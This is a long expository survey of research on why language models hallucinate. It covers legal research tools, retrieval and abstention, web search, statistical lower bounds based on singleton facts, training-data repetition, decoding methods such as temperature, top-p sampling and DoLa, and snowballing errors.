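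The tools also cited cases that courts had overturned or that applied in a different jurisdiction. Such a case can match the question closely and still be the wrong authority. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable unless the source supports the claim for the relevant place, date and court.

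Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so their figures don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in everyday use. The figures are also old. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and the underlying models have improved a great deal since 2024.

*HalluHard* offers a partial update because it takes most of its legal questions from the same set. With web search, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking had hallucination rates of 33.0% and 35.6% on its legal cases. These rates can't be compared directly with those from 2024, because they are measured per claim instead of per answer and come from general models searching the open web. But they give little reason to think that newer models with web search had solved the problem by the end of 2025.

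*Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still gives the 17% to 33% range for commercial legal tools. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That rise could reflect wider use of AI as well as persistent errors, and the count does not separate legal research tools from ordinary chatbots.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

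Joren and colleagues studied how models respond when retrieval returns too little information. They call the retrieved text sufficient if someone could work out a plausible, definite answer from it. Judging sufficiency does not require knowing the correct answer, so a system can do it before it replies. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the documents, and its labels were correct for 93% of 115 test examples. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient documents.

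Models from 2024 often gave wrong answers in these cases instead of abstaining. Adding documents also made them abstain less overall. The share of questions on which they abstained fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may make a model more confident.

Much of this change is desirable, since a model should abstain less once it has the answer. The figures cover all questions, so they do not directly show what happened when the documents were insufficient. But on a question set like Musique, an abstention rate of 18.6% would mean that Gemini answered at least two thirds of the questions with insufficient documents, even though it had declined every question when given no documents. GPT-4o's rate changed little, which suggests that the effect is not universal.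 Gemini's 100% rate also looks more like a reaction to the prompt than a judgment about each question.

Language models can answer correctly even when the documents are insufficient. The strongest models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of such questions, sometimes because they already knew the missing fact and sometimes because they guessed right on a yes-or-no question. A rule to abstain whenever the documents are insufficient would therefore prevent many correct answers.

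Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict hallucinations from the language model's self-reported confidence and whether the retrieved documents are sufficient to answer the question. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. Among the questions it answered, using both signals rather than confidence alone raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, although it didn't help Gemma on the Musique dataset. The researchers also trained models on examples that contained "I don't know", but these models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

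An experiment in *HalluHard* suggests that partial information encourages guessing even without retrieval. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some obscure and others invented. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that models find no trace of an invented title but recognize an obscure one just enough to guess. A retrieved document that mentions the right person but omits the answer could have a similar effect, though neither study tested this directly.

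### Chatbots with search in 2026

Search now works very well for short questions about recent events. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles in six languages, usually within a day of publication. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. When they turned search off for some of the models, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%.

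Over 70% of the remaining errors came from the search itself, when the chatbots found the wrong source or nothing relevant. Accuracy was lowest for Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages reported different details.

The test conditions favored the systems in some ways. BBC articles are easy to find, and the questions came with a list of options. Without the list, the best systems lost a further 11% to 13% of accuracy. The scoring also gave no credit for abstention, so a chatbot that couldn't find the article had an incentive to guess. When the questions contained a subtle false premise, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and one model answered as if the premise were true 64% of the time. The legal tools handled false premises much better in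 2024, so this weakness varies between systems and kinds of question.

Even when a search succeeds, a model may not read the results. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts, such as which club a footballer plays for, that had changed since February 2026, after the models were trained. In August, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It answered that he was, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

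With its normal web search, Luna answered 53.6% of prompts using only the short excerpts on the results page. Its accuracy on open questions was still 93.5%, not counting abstentions. To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the same ten search results for each fact. One of the open-weight models was tested both with and without thinking. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened.

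Differences between the models may explain part of this gap. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, opened pages least often and had the lowest accuracy, which would produce such a gap even if opening pages had no effect. But a more direct test suggests that reading the right page does reduce errors. Gemma-4-31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the right page among the search results, and none when that page was included in its prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the same change only reduced the errors from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

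Walters and colleagues examined the cases in which the page was in the prompt and the model still gave the old answer. They used a technique that estimates which words are most likely at each layer, or stage, of a model's computation. In Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, the new club was rated more likely at first, but the old one was rated more likely in the final layers. The researchers had also written the old club into the prompt as something the model knew, so the old answer could have come from that statement, from training, or from both. They also note that the technique describes the failure but doesn't establish its cause.

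### Which errors retrieval removes

The share of errors that retrieval removes depends on the task. In the news test, search eliminated at least 70% of the wrong answers. Luna answered 23.3% of open questions about changed facts correctly without search and 91.8% with the fixed set of search results, so the results removed almost nine tenths of its errors. In both tests, the answer is a short fact written on a web page. In *HalluHard*, models had to write long answers with citations. Search removed at most about two thirds of their errors, for Opus 4.5 on research and medical questions, and none for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases.

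Many of the remaining errors come from missing information, because retrieval often fails to supply it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) analyzes 20,682 failures by twenty models. Retrieval was at fault in about 49% of them, comprehension in 45% and fabrication in 9%, with some overlap. Retrieval accounts for a larger share of errors in the news test, probably because the main difficulty there is finding one particular article published that day. Better search would reduce errors in both tests.

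Errors made with the right document in the prompt need another explanation. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which tests how AI agents find answers in collections of documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the right document only 4.0% of the time, the lowest rate of any agent. But it also had the highest rate of wrong answers after finding the right page. People taking the same test found the right page but answered wrongly 9.4% of the time, so some of these errors may be ordinary lapses of attention. Others may come from associations learned in pretraining, as Hu and colleagues proposed for the scientists that models mixed up, although those errors almost disappeared once the prompt contained profiles of both scientists.

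Models often answer even when their documents are insufficient, and neither better search nor better reading explains why. Missing knowledge alone doesn't easily explain this either, because a model that has searched and found nothing has clearer evidence in its prompt that it lacks the answer than a model relying on memory. The behavior fits the view that training and scoring favor guessing, but none of these experiments changed the reward for abstaining, so they cannot confirm it.

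## Facts that appear only once in the training data

Kalai and Vempala trace a model's wrong answers to pretraining. They prove that a model that predicts text well must generate false statements at or above a minimum rate. Missing facts, failed recall and failed searches explain why a model doesn't have the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one.

### Predicting text and generating it

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" uses the example of a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins, who ate a tuna sandwich for lunch at a named restaurant on a particular day because of its glowing reviews. People write many sentences like this, so a language model in a phone keyboard is useful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". If the same model writes the whole sentence, it combines a name, a dish, a restaurant and a day that sound right together, and the result is almost always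 false.

Kalai and Vempala call such statements arbitrary, because nothing else in the training text reveals whether they are true. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so the theorem does not cover it. They also assume ideal conditions. Each training document states at most one arbitrary fact, every stated fact is true, plausible falsehoods far outnumber the truths, and no unseen statement is likelier than another to be true. The model writes without a prompt. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

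hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n.

Here n is the number of training documents, F the number of true statements and H the number of plausible false ones. The singleton rate is the fraction of training examples stating a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. In a calibrated model, all the statements generated with about the same probability are together as common in real text as in the model's output. Miscalibration measures how far a model departs from this.

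The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose that 100 documents each give someone's birthday, and 20 of them give a birthday found in none of the others. If we remove one document at random, there is a 20% chance that its birthday is missing from the remaining 99. The chance that the next document will contain a new birthday is therefore also about 20%. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. A calibrated model has to give at least about that share of its output to birthdays that weren't in its training data, and nearly all of these will be false because the training data doesn't indicate which ones are true.

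A model can memorize a birthday it has seen only once, so its errors don't have to fall on the singletons. The singletons indicate how many other birthdays the model has never seen. The singleton rate is a share of documents, not of distinct facts. If 20 of 100 documents each gave a different person's birthday and the other 80 all gave Einstein's, singletons would make up 20% of the documents but 20 of the 21 birthdays.

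### Every language model is also a classifier

The 2024 theorem does not cover questions or abstentions. Kalai and colleagues add both in their *Nature* paper, with a more general argument that links generating text to judging whether a text is valid.

A set of plausible texts can be divided into valid texts V and errors E, which contain |V| and |E| texts respectively. Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in the training data, which contains no errors, and q(x) its probability under the trained model. The model's error rate, err, is the sum of q(x) over all texts in E.

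Now imagine a test in which half the examples come from the training distribution p and the other half are errors picked evenly from E. The task is to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test if one counts x as "valid" when q(x) is above 1/|E| and as "invalid" otherwise. Let m be the share of test examples that this rule misclassifies. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

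The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold, 1/|E|. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above that threshold and the share of training text above it.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the rule's mistakes are errors that it accepts as valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the rule rejects. Their share of the test is half the share of training text that falls below the threshold, and the model generates text from below the threshold as often as it appears in training, to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's output can be valid text from below the threshold, because there are at most |V| such texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The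 rest of the output from below the threshold must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

The bound can be very close to the true error rate. Suppose a model gives all 365 dates equal probability as Kalai's birthday. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the rule rejects them all. It classifies the errors correctly and the true date incorrectly, which makes m 1/2. Since no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

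### The bound for birthdays

To apply this inequality to facts that appear only once, Kalai and colleagues consider questions whose answers follow no pattern. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The training data contain N examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". A question is a singleton if it appears with its correct answer exactly once, and s is the number of singletons divided by N.

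The proof rests on a simple observation. If the training data never answer a question, the trained model would be the same whatever the right answer was. One can therefore imagine someone drawing the right answer after training has finished. On such questions the classifier does no better on average than a coin flip, so 2m is at least about as large as the missing mass, which s estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

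err ≥ s − 2/E_min − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E_min is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and the abstention. The term with N allows for chance in the sampling of the training data.

Suppose s is 0.20, each birthday question has 364 wrong dates, N is 100 million, and the model is perfectly calibrated, so δ is zero. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the sampling term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.015. Subtracting both from s gives a minimum error rate of about 0.18. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that remembers every answer in its training data and guesses only on unseen questions. By their formula, that model's error rate here is at most 0.201, so the lower bound can't be raised much.

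The bound weakens quickly with less data. It falls to 0.08 at one million examples, and at 100,000 the sampling term alone is 0.33, which leaves no bound. The proof then can't guarantee hallucinations, but small training sets don't necessarily cause fewer of them.

The error rate also assumes that people ask each question as often as it occurs in the training text. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A user who mostly asks about obscure people would see a much higher error rate, and one who asks about celebrities would see a lower one.

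### Capitals, birthdays and references

The bound is consistent with models rarely getting countries' capitals wrong, since the training text names each capital many times and s is close to zero. Einstein's birthday also appears often, but many other people's birthdays may appear only once, in an obituary, so s may be higher for birthdays. This is only weak support for the theorem, because the missing-fact explanation also predicts more errors on rare facts.

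Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation, based on facts that appear only once in the training data, does not fit invented references. A paper's title tends to appear on its author's web page, in a CV, on publication servers and in the reference lists of other papers, so few titles should appear only once. They suggest that the cause is instead a "poor model", one that represents a certain kind of information badly even when the training data contain it. Kalai and Vempala had earlier suggested limited capacity, since a model's parameters have to store many things besides titles. They noted that this would justify looking titles up in a database, even one built only from the training data.

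The trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it, is the clearest example of a poor model. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both openings are equally common and these are the only possible endings, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

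The reduction covers errors like these because a poor model is also a poor classifier, which makes m large. But Kalai and colleagues do not estimate m for references in a modern model, so their explanation does not predict how many references a model will invent. The errors that Calderon and colleagues found on Wikipedia facts also fall outside the singleton bound, because the strongest models had stored nearly all of those facts.

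### Training sets with a known singleton rate

Companies don't publish the training data of their leading models, so outsiders can't count the facts that appear in it only once. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) instead built small training sets in which they controlled the rate of such facts. They started with statements from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They repeated each statement a random number of times, using a distribution they could adjust to change the rate, and drew 10,000 training statements from the result.

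They trained bigram models on these sets. A bigram model generates each item based only on the one before it, so it can combine details from different films, for example by pairing *Dune: Part Two* with Christopher Nolan. Each model then generated as many statements as it had trained on. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

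This supports the predicted direction but is a loose test of the bound. At a singleton rate of 100%, a calibrated model that met the theorem's assumptions should have produced almost nothing but false statements. A 50% rate of false statements is possible only if the model was badly calibrated, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. The training sets also differed in how many distinct statements they contained. When the total number of statements is fixed, a set with more singletons has more distinct statements, which gives a bigram model more parts to mix up. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, presumably Kalai and Vempala.

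Miao and Kearns next kept the singleton rate fixed and changed the calibration. They trained bigram models on 5,000 statements and counted some of them twice, which they call upweighting. Upweighting 312 statements, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases, with the largest effects where singletons were most common. It also made calibration considerably worse. When they upweighted nearly all the statements, both effects disappeared because the relative frequencies returned to their original values.

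To see whether this works in neural networks, researchers generated 10,000 artificial biographies and continued training four small, older language models on them. In T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training reduced hallucinations by roughly 40%. In both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repetition at the end of training increased hallucinations. Repetition at the start reduced them by only 8% to 10% in the GPT-2 models and made no difference to the final rate in the T5 models. A developer could not have predicted from the theorem which schedule would help.

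The hallucination rates in these experiments come from text that the models wrote freely, and this limits what upweighting can do for a user. Miao and Kearns think upweighting works by concentrating a model's output on statements it has learned well, and *Innovation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why that would help. If true statements are rare among the plausible ones, nearly all the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data goes to false ones, so a model that makes fewer new statements will also make fewer false ones.

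A user who asks for Kalai's birthday has already chosen the person the model must answer about. Miao and Kearns tested this kind of question separately, for example by having a model complete a sentence that gives a name and stops just before the birthday. T5-Small's accuracy on these questions was about the same after upweighting as just before it, while a model that continued ordinary training kept improving slightly. The paper's claim that upweighting does not sacrifice accuracy is therefore true relative to the model just before upweighting, but not relative to continued ordinary training.

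### Two meanings of inevitable

The singleton bound does not make hallucination inevitable for assistants, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading it that way. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The inequality allows this because such a model is badly calibrated. If real text gives a date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time, the model abstains far too often and δ is 0.9, which cancels the rest of the bound. A model that only copies training documents also avoids errors. Both models are bad at predicting new text, and pretraining rewards predicting it well.

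The bound therefore applies to base models only so far as they are calibrated. This requirement is weak in one respect, because the inequality needs calibration at only a single threshold, and even a model that gives every text the same probability satisfies it. But the usual evidence that real base models are calibrated is indirect. The GPT-4 calibration chart comes from a multiple-choice test, and Kalai and Vempala point out that this is not the kind of calibration their theorem uses.

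Post-training can make a model less calibrated, so that the theorem no longer applies to it. The model could then make fewer errors, but it won't necessarily do so. The post-trained models that Huang and colleagues tested were less calibrated than their base versions and made many more confident errors. To explain why errors survive post-training, Kalai and colleagues point instead to how developers score models.

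Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a much broader conclusion using a different argument. They treat a language model as a program that returns one output for every input, and use a second program, f, to define the correct outputs. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of f on at least one input. They show that for any list of models that a program can generate, there is some f for which every model on the list hallucinates.

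The proof uses diagonalization, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to compare infinite sets. It numbers all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all the possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question must also differ from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

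This result holds for any network design, prompt and amount of training data, so it is more general than the singleton bound. But it relies on a definition of truth built to contradict the models. It does not show that any model must get birthdays wrong, and it gives no error rate. Xu and colleagues list some natural tasks that today's models also fail, such as writing out every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes exponentially more steps as n grows. They acknowledge that their proof does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing power, which would include most factual questions.

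The theorem applies only to models that learn solely from examples and eventually answer something they were not trained on. It does not cover a model that never answers, which never hallucinates, or a model that can consult outside knowledge such as a database.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof but deny that it matters in practice. A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely hallucinate, if people hardly ever ask those questions. For example, it might fail only on questions more than a million words long. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with a suitable training method and enough good data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. They conclude that when real models fail, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

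That conclusion is compatible with the singleton bound, which concerns models trained on too little data to cover the facts. If the number of facts were fixed and the data kept growing, each fact would eventually appear many times and s would fall toward zero. Kalai and Vempala doubt that this happens on the web, because in many collections of text and other data, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once no matter how large the collection becomes. So even though enough data would solve the problem in theory, it may be impossible to collect enough for facts like birthdays.

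### Changing the training data

The singleton bound already assumes error-free training data, so cleaning the data cannot lower it. Adding documents helps if they state facts that were missing. Repeating existing documents reduces the number of facts that appear exactly once, but not the missing mass. If a developer copies every obituary in the data, the singleton count drops to zero, but the copies contain no new birthdays. Turing's estimate fails in this case because it assumes that the documents are independent samples. When repetition does reduce hallucinations, as in the upweighting experiments, it does so by changing which statements the model is most likely to produce, and perhaps by helping it memorize the repeated ones.

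Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, and Miao and Kearns present their results as a challenge to doing this everywhere. But they acknowledge that removing duplicates prevents overfitting, which is when a model memorizes its examples and handles new ones badly. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether repetition harms skills such as arithmetic. Repetition may also lead a model to bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. The evidence supports trying selective repetition in larger models, but does not yet justify leaving duplicates in a web-scale dataset.

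A model trained on text that includes "I don't know" can still abstain on the wrong questions, although this fix looks more promising because developers want models to abstain. The *Nature* theorem already allows for abstentions in the training text, and the calibrated model in Kalai and colleagues' proof illustrates the problem. Suppose the training text answers half of all birthday questions and abstains on the rest, regardless of whose birthday it is. The model learns to abstain half the time. On birthdays it has never seen, it guesses the other half of the time and is nearly always wrong. It also abstains half the time on birthdays it has memorized, withholding answers it could have given correctly.

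Adding more abstentions to the training data would further reduce the error rate, but also the number of correct answers. An "I don't know" in a document reflects what its writer knew, which has little to do with what the model will learn. To be useful, the abstentions would have to cover the facts the model fails to learn, and a developer can find those only by testing the trained model.

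## Changing how the next word is chosen

According to the decoding explanation, a model can rank the right answer first and still give a wrong one, because the procedure that chooses its words can select a lower-ranked option. Researchers have tested this by changing the procedure without changing the model.

### Four possible answers

Suppose a model answers a question with a single word, and it assigns a probability of 0.4 to the true answer and 0.2 to each of three false ones. Greedy decoding picks the most probable answer, so it is always right here. Sampling at temperature 1 picks each answer in proportion to its probability, so it is wrong 60% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the true answer's probability to 57% (0.16/0.28) and lowers the error rate to 43%. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which raises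 the error rate to 68%.

Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 changes nothing here, because any three of the answers have a combined probability of at most 0.8, so the fourth must be kept too. With p = 0.5, sampling keeps only the true answer and one false answer, and the error rate is 33%.

If one of the false answers has probability 0.4 instead, and the true answer has 0.2 like the other two false answers, greedy decoding is wrong every time. The table gives the chance of a wrong answer in both cases, with ties broken at random.

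| Decoding rule | True answer ranks first | A false answer ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 43% | 86% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 80% |
| Temperature 2 | 68% | 77% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 60% | 80% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 33% | 89% |

The rules that help most in one case do the most harm in the other. None of them changes the order of the answers or uses any information about which case applies.

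### Less randomness in free-running text

Lee and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 on base models of five sizes, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. The models continued short prompts on topics that have a Wikipedia article, and a program extracted names and similar details from the output. Any detail missing from the article counted as an error. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, 33.3% of the largest model's details were errors, compared with 20.9% under greedy decoding. For the smallest model, the figures were 63.7% and 48.6%. Reducing randomness therefore cut the error rate by over a third for the largest model and by about a quarter for the smallest.

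Sampling is more likely to introduce an error in longer text. If a model has a 1% chance of drawing a wrong word at each of 100 factual details, and the draws are independent, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong.

Greedy decoding has a cost, though. The 530-billion-parameter model, given a sentence about lung cancer, repeated the same estimate from the American Cancer Society over and over. Lee and colleagues therefore designed factual-nucleus sampling, which lowers p as a sentence proceeds. They reasoned that "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot yet be false, while the words that complete it can. For the t-th token of a sentence, the rule sets

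pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹),

and returns to the starting value when a new sentence begins. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and a floor ω of 0.3, the value is down to 0.39 by the ninth token. In the first case of the example above, only the true answer would then remain.

In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, these settings produced errors in 42.1% of details, compared with 52.4% for ordinary top-p sampling and 39.9% for greedy decoding. The repetition score was 7.1%, against 33.1% for greedy decoding. The method thus keeps most of greedy decoding's accuracy with much less repetition.

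The error measure is rough, because it counts a true detail from outside the article as false. Greedy text that repeats itself also makes fewer different claims, which may make it look more accurate than it is. Even with greedy decoding, the largest model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. In that case the model ranked the false answer, or at least its first word, as most likely.

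### Temperature in newer models

Recent tests on question answering find much smaller effects. For *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues wrote 1,094 questions about little-known details on which reputable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They ran four recent open-weight models at temperatures 0 and 1 with everything else fixed, and counted a response as a failure if it gave none of the documented answers or added a wrong one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changed each model's failure rate by at most 1.4 percentage points; three models improved and Gemma-4-31B got worse.

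The test also counts abstentions as failures, so it does not isolate false answers. Still, the contrast with the 12 points Lee and colleagues found is large. They tested base models writing freely, while these four models are post-trained, generate reasoning before they answer and reply in at most three sentences. Huang and colleagues' counts of confident errors suggest that post-training also tends to concentrate probability on one answer, and when one answer has nearly all the probability, any decoding rule will almost always pick it.

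Tests that supply a document give similar results. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best accuracy in 60% of them, well above the 25% expected if temperature made no difference. But accuracy rarely differed by more than 3 points between a model's best and worst temperatures, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores for similarity to the reference answer barely changed between temperatures 0 and 1, though Falcon-7B's fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

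*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose in every model and dataset, which seems to contradict these results. But the test used only questions that each model had already answered correctly. This selects for cases where the true answer ranks first, so extra randomness can do little except lower accuracy.

Low temperatures can also entrench a mistake. Lamba and colleagues list greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling among the causes of hallucination, because these methods reinforce whatever associations dominated in training. The right-hand column of the table above shows this case, and how often it occurs depends on the model and the questions.

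### Contrasting layers, or answers with and without a document

Temperature and top-p sampling cannot promote a true answer above a false one. The method in *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) can, because it uses information from inside the network. A language model processes text in a stack of layers and normally computes its word probabilities from the last one. DoLa also computes them from an earlier layer and favors words whose probability has grown between the two. In the paper's example, about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" looks plausible from the early layers on, while the probability of "Olympia" rises only in the later ones.

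At each step, DoLa picks the earlier layer M whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer N. It then scores each word x by

log [q_N(x) / q_M(x)],

where q is the probability at the given layer. Suppose the last layer gives Seattle 0.4 and Olympia 0.2, and the earlier layer gave them 0.4 and 0.05. The ratios are 1 and 4, so Olympia now comes first. To keep the method from promoting absurd words, it discards any word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability in the last layer.

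Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on Meta's LLaMA models, mainly with TruthfulQA, which tests for copied misconceptions more than for invented facts. In a version with several true and false options, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's score from 40.6% to 63.8% and LLaMA-65B's from 46.9% to 64.6%. But when the model had to rank the single best option first, LLaMA-65B improved only from 30.8% to 31.1%, and LLaMA-33B got slightly worse. So in the larger models, DoLa shifted probability toward true options but did little to change which option came first.

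When LLaMA-33B wrote its own answers, DoLa cut its refusals from 38.1% to 8.2%. Its truthfulness score fell from 62.5% to 56.4% because TruthfulQA counts a refusal as truthful. The model gave false answers to 43.6% of all questions, up from 37.5%, even though the share of truthful answers among those it gave rose from about 39% to 53%. The other three LLaMA sizes became more truthful overall, but they had refused less to begin with.

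Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, reran DoLa as a baseline for their own variants. On the version of TruthfulQA with several true options, LLaMA-7B gained 16 points, compared with 23 in the original paper. Gemma-7B gained 10 and Mistral-7B 8. On a test of choosing the factual continuation of a Wikipedia passage, LLaMA-65B fell from 72.1% to 70.4%, although the researchers ran this model at reduced numerical precision. The benefit on TruthfulQA therefore seems real but smaller than first reported. All these tests were multiple choice, and the models are several generations old.

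Studies of image-reading models raise a further doubt about contrastive decoding, which developers have adapted to stop these models from describing objects that are not in the picture. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) and *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) both trace much of the reported gain to the rule that discards improbable words. That rule narrows sampling until it resembles greedy decoding, and the contrast itself adds nothing in free-form answers. DoLa uses the same rule, so any test of it on written answers needs greedy decoding as the comparison. The criticism does not directly apply to DoLa's multiple-choice results, which don't involve sampling. Greedy decoding alone may not help much either. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), a small image-reading model had a hallucination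 rate of 34% with greedy decoding and 36% with top-p sampling.

Context-aware decoding uses a similar contrast, computing the next-word probabilities with and without a document in the prompt and amplifying the difference. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports a 14.3% gain for LLaMA on measures of factual accuracy in summaries. The method works best when the document contradicts what the model learned in training, as when Qwen3-8B named a footballer's old club despite having the updated page in its prompt. But the document must contain the answer, and the method would amplify a mistake in it just as much.

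### Defending an early mistake

Decoding does not go back to change earlier words, so a wrong word can influence everything after it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, using 1,500 yes-or-no questions in three sets. One set was about whether a number is prime, another about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether a series of flights connects two cities.

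GPT-4 answered 83.4% of the questions incorrectly under greedy decoding. It nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. For example, it wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new conversation, the researchers asked GPT-4 about the justification alone, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13. It rejected 87% of its own false claims. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues call such claims snowballed hallucinations, because they result from the model staying consistent with an earlier mistake and not from a lack of knowledge.

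The design exaggerates the error rate because every question in a set has the same correct answer. A model that tends to answer "No" gets almost the whole prime-number set wrong. The same tendency would make it reject the false factors later, so that set is weak evidence that it recognizes its mistakes. The other two sets are stronger evidence because GPT-4 first answered "Yes" and later answered "No". It rejected 74% of its false claims about senators and 94% of those about flights.

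Adding randomness by raising the temperature to 0.9 did not help. GPT-4 was still wrong on 81.7% of the questions, so in most cases the wrong first word must have had nearly all the probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, might avoid committing to an answer too early, but they could not try it through OpenAI's interface.

Asking GPT-4 to think step by step removed most of its errors, reducing its error rate to 3.9%. These problems take several steps to solve, and the instruction lets the model take those steps before it commits to an answer. Of the 58 errors that remained, 55 still snowballed, meaning GPT-4 made a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

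Snowballing also occurs in longer answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had models write about people and other topics, then had Claude check each claim by web search. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. The pattern also held among answers that mixed true and false claims, so hard topics are less likely to explain it.

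Chakrabarti's figures don't support his conclusion that bigger models are generally less reliable. After a true claim, the 8-billion-parameter model made a false one 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. After a false claim, the rates were about 50% and 80%. The larger model's errors cluster more, but it makes fewer of them.

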